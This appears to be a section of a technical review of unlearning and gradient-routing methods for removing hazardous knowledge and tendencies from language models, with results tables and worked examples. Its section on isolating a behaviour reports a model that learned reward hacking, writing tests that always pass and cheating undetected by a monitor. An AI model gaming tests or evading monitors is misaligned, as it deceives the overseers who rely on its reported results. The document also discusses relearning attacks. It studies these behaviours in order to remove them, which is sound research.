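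To interpret the components, the team projected them onto the vocabulary of a smaller Llama model. The top components corresponded to common words such as "the" and "in", or to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks". The low-ranked components gave no readable words. The evidence that they carry niche facts comes instead from the forget-set sentences that extend furthest along them, many of which contain narrow details such as the name of a virus strain. But the contrast is not always clear. In a Qwen model, one of the top sentences for a low-ranked component contains only the basic fact that *Bordetella pertussis*, which causes whooping cough, is a bacterium.

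The researchers also measured where each method changes the weights. Within the analysed components, four earlier methods placed 33–41% of their update's squared size in the top 50 components, while RepSelect placed about 6% there. An even spread over 400 components would place 12.5% there. Relearning placed 34% there, so it changes the model along many of the same directions as the earlier methods and can easily undo their effect. But about two thirds of the relearning update within the analysed components lies outside the top 50, so RepSelect reduces the overlap with relearning but doesn't eliminate it.

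### A puzzle in the variance ratios

Sondej and colleagues conclude that the top components are shared with the retain set and the lower ones are specific to the forget set. Their variance ratios seem to show the opposite. In the table, the last row and the last column are calculated from the published shares:

| Components | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Ratio | Retain variance per component |
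|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 | 0.45% |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 | 0.18% |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 | 0.09% |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 | 0.05% |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 | 0.04% |
| All others | 35.1% | 72.2% | 0.5 | 0.02% |

The top ten components are the most specific to the forget set, as measured by the ratio. A second analysis in the paper supports this. Forget-set texts activate the top components more strongly than retain-set texts do, and the reverse holds for the lowest components. The top components evidently reflect the subject of the forget set rather than content that both sets use equally.

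The case for damping these components depends on the last column, not the ratio, because changing the weights along a direction does more damage if ordinary text varies a lot along it. Suppose the unlearning gradient is 20 along one broad direction and 1 along each of 100 narrow ones. The retain loss has a curvature of 100 along the broad direction and 1 along each narrow one. The squared gradient divided by the curvature is 4 for the broad direction and 1 for each narrow one, so the broad direction looks like the best single direction to unlearn along.

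If the retain loss is allowed to rise by 0.5, a step along the plain gradient raises the forget loss by only about 2.5, because the broad direction uses up almost the entire allowance. If we first divide each part of the gradient by its curvature, the forget loss rises by about 10.2. Leaving out the broad direction gives 10. Unlearning therefore works best when it spreads the change over many narrow directions, even if none of them is especially specific to the forget set.

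### The RepSelect update

RepSelect changes only the MLP matrices. The procedure is:

1. Briefly train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set, so that the unwanted content shows up in the gradients.
2. Add up the unlearning gradient of each weight matrix over the whole forget set, without changing the weights.
3. Remove the adapter and compute the gradient's top 512 singular directions.
4. Damp these directions on both the input side and the output side.
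5. Change the original weights once, in proportion to the damped gradient.

Using the weight gradient avoids separately calculating how the activations vary. The gradient's top 50 input directions overlapped by 65% with the top 50 activation components, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

Damping multiplies the part of a vector along direction *i* by λₘᵢₙ/λᵢ, where λᵢ is that direction's singular value and λₘᵢₙ is the smallest of the top 512. It leaves directions outside the top 512 unchanged. If there were only three top directions, with singular values of 10, 5 and 2, the factors would be 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Damping one side of the gradient would make all three singular values 2. Damping the other side as well would make them 0.4, 0.8 and 2, so the direction that was strongest would become the weakest of the three.

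The main experiments took the singular directions from the forget-set gradient, but the team now recommends the retain-set gradient, because the damage to general skills depends on how the model uses a direction on ordinary text. Damping a direction that is common in the forget set but rare in the retain set weakens the unlearning and does very little to protect those skills.

The recommended variant also divides by the squared singular values. The most efficient update divides the gradient by the curvature of the retain loss, as in the example with the broad and narrow directions. Under K-FAC, the approximation used in the deletion experiments, this means dividing by the variance of the retain activations on one side and of the output gradients on the other. The squared singular values of the retain gradient approximate these variances. A gradient is a sum of many outer products, and if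 the output gradients of different tokens are unrelated, the cross terms mostly cancel when the gradient is squared, leaving a weighted sum of squared activations.

Like the edit by Merullo and colleagues, RepSelect spares the high-curvature directions. It changes the other directions only as far as the forget set requires, whereas that edit deletes them.

### Results on three models

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect against five other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Three of the five datasets covered knowledge: hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity and facts about real people. The other two covered tendencies to give abusive answers about animals and to flatter the user. The researchers stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had moved a set distance from the original model's.

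In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method, with a median of 10. The detailed results for Llama on hazardous biology compare it with NPO, which adapts preference training to unlearning. The numbers are average probabilities per token of the correct answer:

| Condition | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
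|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After relearning on related facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After training on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| After rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

A tester who knew how RepSelect works did no better than one who didn't. Adding examples to the prompt also recovered very little.

The paper reports that MMLU scores changed by no more than 1–2%, and the largest drop in its detailed results is half a point. After relearning, the answers the model wrote to the biology questions had a 16.9% word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for the best competing method. Some overlap is unavoidable because answers share common words.

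Deeper removal did more damage to general skills. When the team relaxed the limit on general disruption thirtyfold, the answer probability after relearning fell to 0.5%, but the MMLU score dropped from 71.3% to 49.4%. This method can therefore only partly separate hazardous facts from general skills.

Several ablations support the design:

- Without damping, the method failed to unlearn within the disruption limit.
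- With retain-set directions and squared singular values, damping both sides worked better than damping either one alone in 14 of 15 cases.
- With forget-set directions, results improved up to about 128 damped directions and then changed little up to 1,024.
- Leaving out the temporary adapter had little effect on hazardous knowledge, but cost 14–66% of the benefit on the other three datasets.

The team also confined the update to one band of components at a time. Updates in lower-variance bands generally produced more unlearning, and relearning reversed less of it. On abusive answers, one Qwen model initially unlearned more in the high-variance bands, but relearning reversed more of that effect. These results are more direct evidence than the overlap percentages because the team changed where the edit took place and measured the result.

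The forget sets contained only between 250 and 894 texts, and removing all dangerous biology or cybersecurity knowledge would require far more. The researchers also left the attention matrices unchanged and ran some of the robustness tests on only two models and two datasets.

Another gap is the lack of a comparison model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger define a fully unlearned model as one whose weights contain no information about the correct answer. RepSelect lowers the correct answer's probability without a floor, so it could make that answer less likely than it would be in a model that never learned the facts, and the unusually low probability would itself be a clue to the answer. Models that keep the knowledge separate during pretraining, covered in the next section, offer one comparison with unlearning.

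### Independent evidence from minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026). They tracked how Llama's activations changed along each principal component. Existing unlearning methods mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in minor components.

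Their explanation is that training moves faster along directions in which the inputs vary more. In a linear approximation, relearning for *T* steps reverses a share of roughly

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

of the change along a component with variance σ², where *c* is a constant. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 4.5% of the change along the second. The formula alone would predict full recovery after enough training. The researchers therefore add that minor components differ so much from one example to the next that related texts give little consistent signal about how to restore them.

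Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the mean and a few top components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. CIR instead filters the gradients, so the two can work together. The team tested both with MLP Breaking, a loss from the CIR paper that makes MLP outputs perpendicular to their original values. For hazardous biology, the scores were:

| Method | MMLU | Hazardous questions after unlearning | After relearning |
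|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 56.1% | 29.0% | 69.0% |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

Guessing would give about 25% accuracy. The earlier methods show the two usual failures, damage to MMLU performance and recovery of the hazardous knowledge, while CIR avoids most of both. MCU adds little on its own but improves results when combined with CIR. This benefit remained when Xiao and colleagues compared models with nearly equal accuracy before relearning.

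They also ran a control that many studies of weight directions lack, using the combined method to remove the same number of top, middle or random directions from the activations. Accuracy after relearning was 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%, compared with 29.7% for CIR alone. On hazardous cybersecurity, it was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%, compared with 37.2% for CIR alone. Only removing the top directions clearly lowered accuracy, so the benefit depends on which directions the method removes.

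Avoiding dominant components is one way to improve CIR. Another is to combine it with sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flatter regions of the loss. On the cybersecurity questions, this combination lowered accuracy after relearning to 28.5%, but MCU did better on the other two datasets.

### Facts, tendencies and broad skills

These results suggest that many of the weight changes that can remove a specific fact have little effect on general skills. The averaging argument from the deletion experiments predicts this, since few texts use any particular fact. But successful unlearning outside the dominant directions doesn't show that a fact is stored in a small set of directions, because a layer with 4,096 input directions still has 3,584 after excluding the top 512. The edit could also block access to a fact instead of changing the weights that store it, although the relearning results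 make simple hiding less likely.

Tendencies are harder to remove than knowledge. On Llama, RepSelect reduced the per-token probability of hazardous biology answers after relearning by 77%, but that of abusive answers about animals by only 13%. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction on each of 50 tokens would leave about 0.1% of the original probability of the whole answer. But that calculation applies to one exact wording, and the model could still give other abusive answers, so the behaviour need not become a thousand times rarer.

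Sondej and Yang had anticipated this difficulty. CIR treats common patterns as irrelevant to the target, which is reasonable when the target is an obscure fact. But the patterns behind deception or power-seeking may be common in ordinary text, so protecting every common pattern could also protect those tendencies.

*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the examples in a forget set from the wider abilities a model may derive from them, such as transferable reasoning skills. Removing the examples does not necessarily remove those abilities. Removing a broad skill can also damage performance on ordinary text, as it did in the SCALPEL experiments.

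Some researchers now try to remove whole capabilities. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, first locate the parts of a model that a capability depends on, then restrict the edit to directions that interfere less with other skills. They report that this preserves more general performance than editing the whole model, especially when the forgetting is stronger. Such methods may extend selective removal beyond facts, but the evidence is much stronger for facts, because an edit can safely change fewer directions when many kinds of text require the skill being removed.

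## Separating skills during training

Unlearning starts from a model in which training has already mixed dangerous knowledge with everything else. Developers could instead control which weights learn from which data, then delete one part of the network. This has worked well for removing bodies of knowledge from models with up to 5 billion parameters. There is hardly any evidence that it would work for broad abilities such as reasoning, planning or persuasion, and there are good reasons to expect difficulty.

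### Gradient routing

The idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. The whole network takes part in every prediction, but the label on each piece of training data determines which weights can learn from it. During the backward pass, a mask multiplies the gradient by 1 where learning is allowed and by 0 where it is not. To make a body of knowledge removable, the team:

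1. adds extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model;
2. trains the model on everything, but lets labelled text on the unwanted subject update mainly the extra neurons in those layers;
3. deletes the extra neurons and briefly fine-tunes the model on other text to repair the damage.

The extra neurons define a subspace of weight directions that the developers choose before training, so they don't have to search for one afterwards.

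In one test, the team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text, so it initially damaged general skill at least as much. The team then repaired the model with general text and retrained it on two of the hazardous texts. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology but only 0.03 higher on general text, which means that the model gave the correct token a probability about 17% lower on hazardous biology and 3% lower on general text. The increase on hazardous biology barely changed when the team excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

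### Absorption

When some dangerous text is unlabelled, gradient routing may work better than removing the labelled text from the training data. This is because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The network tends to process unlabelled text on the same subject with the part that the labelled text has trained, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject.

Suppose a model's skill on a subject is *r* + *f*, where *f* is a removable weight, *r* is a weight elsewhere in the model, and a total of 1 is perfect. Labelled examples update only *f*, while unlabelled ones update both weights equally. Each update is proportional to the remaining error, 1 − *r* − *f*. If half of the examples have labels and the order is random, *f* grows twice as fast as *r*, and training ends at *f* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/3. Deleting *f* then removes two thirds of the skill. If the labelled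 examples come first, *f* reaches 1 before the unlabelled ones begin, and *r* stays at 0. Data filtering discards the labelled half, but *r* still reaches 1 through training on the unlabelled half.

The removable part has to be active when the model trains on unlabelled text. DEMix, an earlier modular design, switches it off for such text, so the rest of the network learns the subject to reduce the remaining error. Cloud and colleagues tested both designs on a small model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than data filtering did, while DEMix failed. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew as more data was routed.

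### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), a variant from December 2025, reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In its main experiment, the reserved part was 64 of each layer's 4,096 MLP neurons and one of its 32 attention heads, the parallel units that let a model use earlier tokens. Labelled text on the subject updates only the reserved weights, while unlabelled text can update all the model's weights.

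The developers first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the models' Spanish ability. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, SGTM removed more of this ability than filtering out the labeled 99% did, at any given level of English performance. However, the SGTM model learned English more slowly and finished at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

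They also measured how much the rest of the network learned from unlabelled Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With data filtering, this share is 100% by definition. The method's share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These figures may somewhat understate how much Spanish the network learned, because the team calculated them without its usual correction for models that merely give all Spanish words a low probability.

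The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The labels applied to whole articles, so articles on other subjects could still contain some biology. The team compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well:

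| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative values for general knowledge because filtering replaced the missing articles with more general text. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but it damaged related subjects much more than the weak filter. The claim that SGTM is better than filtering rests on comparing models that perform equally well on the other subjects.

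To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, the team fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model's performance on biology. A model unlearned with RMU after training needed 50 steps, while the SGTM model needed 350. The model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 350 steps, and the one trained on weakly filtered data needed 325. By this test, SGTM removes knowledge about as thoroughly as never training on the labelled articles.

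Strong isolation has a drawback if developers also want a version with the knowledge intact. With the default settings, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, matching an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Letting biology text update more of the network reduced this gap to 30%, and deletion still removed most of the knowledge.

### Modules that can be switched on and off

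Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are designed to provide versions of a model with and without a sensitive skill. Researchers at AE Studio, working with the AI developer Anthropic, described the method in July 2026 in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues). Each MLP layer has a large core and one small module for each sensitive domain. When the model trains on text from a domain, the core and that domain's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from this text, but the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time (half in the main experiment). On general text, the core usually works without any module. After training, a developer could leave the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else.

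The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models on general text, on the domains left on and on those switched off, using a fifth of their combined training computation. It also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a removed domain much better than MaxEnt, an unlearning method. An attacker with far more data could probably restore some of the knowledge, as with filtered models.

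Roland and colleagues then removed the labels from half of the data. After deletion, GRAM had the same loss on the removed domains as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while filtering matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through. This supports absorption, but the missing labels were chosen at random. A real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, so the labelled examples might teach the module too little about them.

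With complete labels, GRAM had no clear advantage over the simpler approach of training a model on filtered data and adding one LoRA adapter per domain. The adapters worked about as well as GRAM at all seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM was better when several domains were enabled at once, whereas combining adapters reduced performance.

With both approaches and with filtering, models with a domain removed fell further behind ordinary models in that domain as size increased. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed domains than smaller ones. They describe the research as preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. They evaluated only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an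 assistant. The most basic limit they mention, which also applies to filtering, is that a general ability and a dangerous one may be too closely related to separate cleanly.

More precise labels can separate some closely related subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered single tokens instead of whole documents to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology questions.

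### Isolating a behaviour

The same approach can be applied to a model's tendencies. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to solve number puzzles by writing a solution and a test for it. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, or in two subtler ways that their automatic monitor could not detect.

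When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned to cheat without being detected on about 26% of puzzles. They then left the rewards unchanged and added two sets of new neurons, one of them removable, to the frozen model. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the removable set, and all others updated both. Before deletion, the model wrote worthless tests on up to 38% of puzzles. Deleting the removable set brought all kinds of cheating close to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without this routing of updates, the model cheated on about 22% of puzzles.

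This result doesn't depend on absorption, because the subtler kinds of cheating never became common in the routed model. The easy kind already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from others. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In the two-language experiment, the SGTM team found that Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did, but Ward's team saw no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests.

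The method removes a tendency, whereas SGTM and GRAM are meant to remove knowledge. The frozen model still has the knowledge needed to write a worthless test. Useful skills may also end up in the removable neurons, because ordinary successful attempts update both sets of neurons. In several settings, models trained with the method learned the intended task less well than models trained with a simple penalty.

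### Skills that depend on other skills

Routing is easiest when a skill can be learned on its own. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built a task in which some skills depend on others. The input has 64 binary digits and four switches. Each switch selects four particular digits, and the network has to predict whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. If all four switches are on, it has to do this for all 16 selected digits together.

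Of 40 networks trained on the four simple tasks and the combined one, 27 learned the combined task. None of the 40 trained only on the combined task learned it, although every training example was relevant. A network that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine four answers. If the four counts are odd, even, odd and odd, for example, the total is odd. A network that hasn't learned them has to find the right 16 digits out of 64. There are about 490 trillion possible sets of 16, compared with about 635,000 sets of four for a simple task. A set with one wrong digit predicts the answer no better than guessing, so training gives no sign that the set is nearly right.

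Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and many useful systems learn from narrow data. But if a dangerous skill is built from harmless ones in this way, the general part of the network will learn the harmless skills from ordinary data. A removable module might then contain only the last step, which could be easy to relearn.

Michaud's team also studied where such skills end up after ordinary training. They trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family, and briefly retrained what was left. Some of the other family's combined skill often survived, though the result varied between networks. When they deleted parts of a language model with 1 billion parameters and retrained it on Python code, deleting random components worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python.

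These results show that skills are spread over many neurons, but they don't rule out a skill that occupies a few weight directions, because a single direction can involve many neurons. The team also used a simple method for choosing neurons and tested the language model only on Python. In the small networks, extra training that penalised the use of many neurons separated the two families well, so the way skills are distributed by default is a poor guide to how training could distribute them.

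### Bodies of knowledge and broad abilities

A fact is a good candidate for isolation because most text doesn't need it. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) applied this idea to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, every article used 500 shared neurons and its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Nobody labelled which facts were unique to an article, but switching off its selected neurons removed most of those facts and kept the ones that also appeared elsewhere, much as if the team had retrained the model without the article.

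Ghosal and colleagues explain this by interference. Every article updates the shared neurons, which disturbs what they learn about a rare fact from one article. That article's own neurons are disturbed much less, so they learn the fact first and leave little error for the shared neurons to correct. Anything that many articles reinforce builds up in the shared neurons.

The same process makes a broad ability hard to isolate. If reasoning helps to predict ordinary text, the shared neurons will learn it from that text. GRAM makes this almost unavoidable, because its core usually has to predict general text without any module. Developers could delete a "reasoning module" trained on labelled proofs and puzzles, but the core would keep whatever reasoning it had learned from the rest of the data. If they managed to keep that reasoning out of the core too, the model would presumably become worse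 at general text.

Labelling the data would also be much harder. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated which training documents most influenced a model's answers. For 55% of factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 documents that most influenced a 7-billion-parameter model, but this almost never happened for reasoning questions. Reasoning drew on a broader set of documents, each of which had less influence, and many of the same documents influenced other problems of the same type. A developer could find the documents that teach a fact about a virus, but the documents that teach reasoning may make up much of the training data.

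Some studies find differences between knowledge and reasoning inside models. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, 2025) reports that knowledge lies mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found systematically different internal patterns for tasks that depend mostly on knowledge and tasks that depend mostly on reasoning, but it treats the two as ends of a continuum and makes no causal claim. Different patterns don't show that either can be removed without the other. Merullo's deletion experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that a model can lose recitation and keep most of its reasoning. The relevant test here would be to remove reasoning while keeping knowledge, which none of these studies attempts.

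A model may store even a single fact in several places. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that models use almost separate sets of components for the same fact in different tasks. Removing a fact after training could therefore work for one kind of question and fail for another. Routing might avoid this problem because it can send all text on a subject to one module, whatever the task.

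There is even less evidence on separating planning and persuasion. The closest experiment is a small one by Cloud and colleagues, who trained an agent to walk to two kinds of square on a grid and routed each goal to a separate module. When the agent used only one module, it sought the kind of square assigned to that module. It could still navigate the grid, so the experiment separated the two goals without isolating the ability to navigate. The team lists how to choose data for isolating broad abilities as an open problem.

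Developers can still limit what a model can do with a broad ability by removing the knowledge a task requires. A model with little knowledge of virology will be bad at planning a virology experiment, however well it plans in general. This protection is weaker if a user can put the missing information in the prompt, and SGTM's developers expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering.
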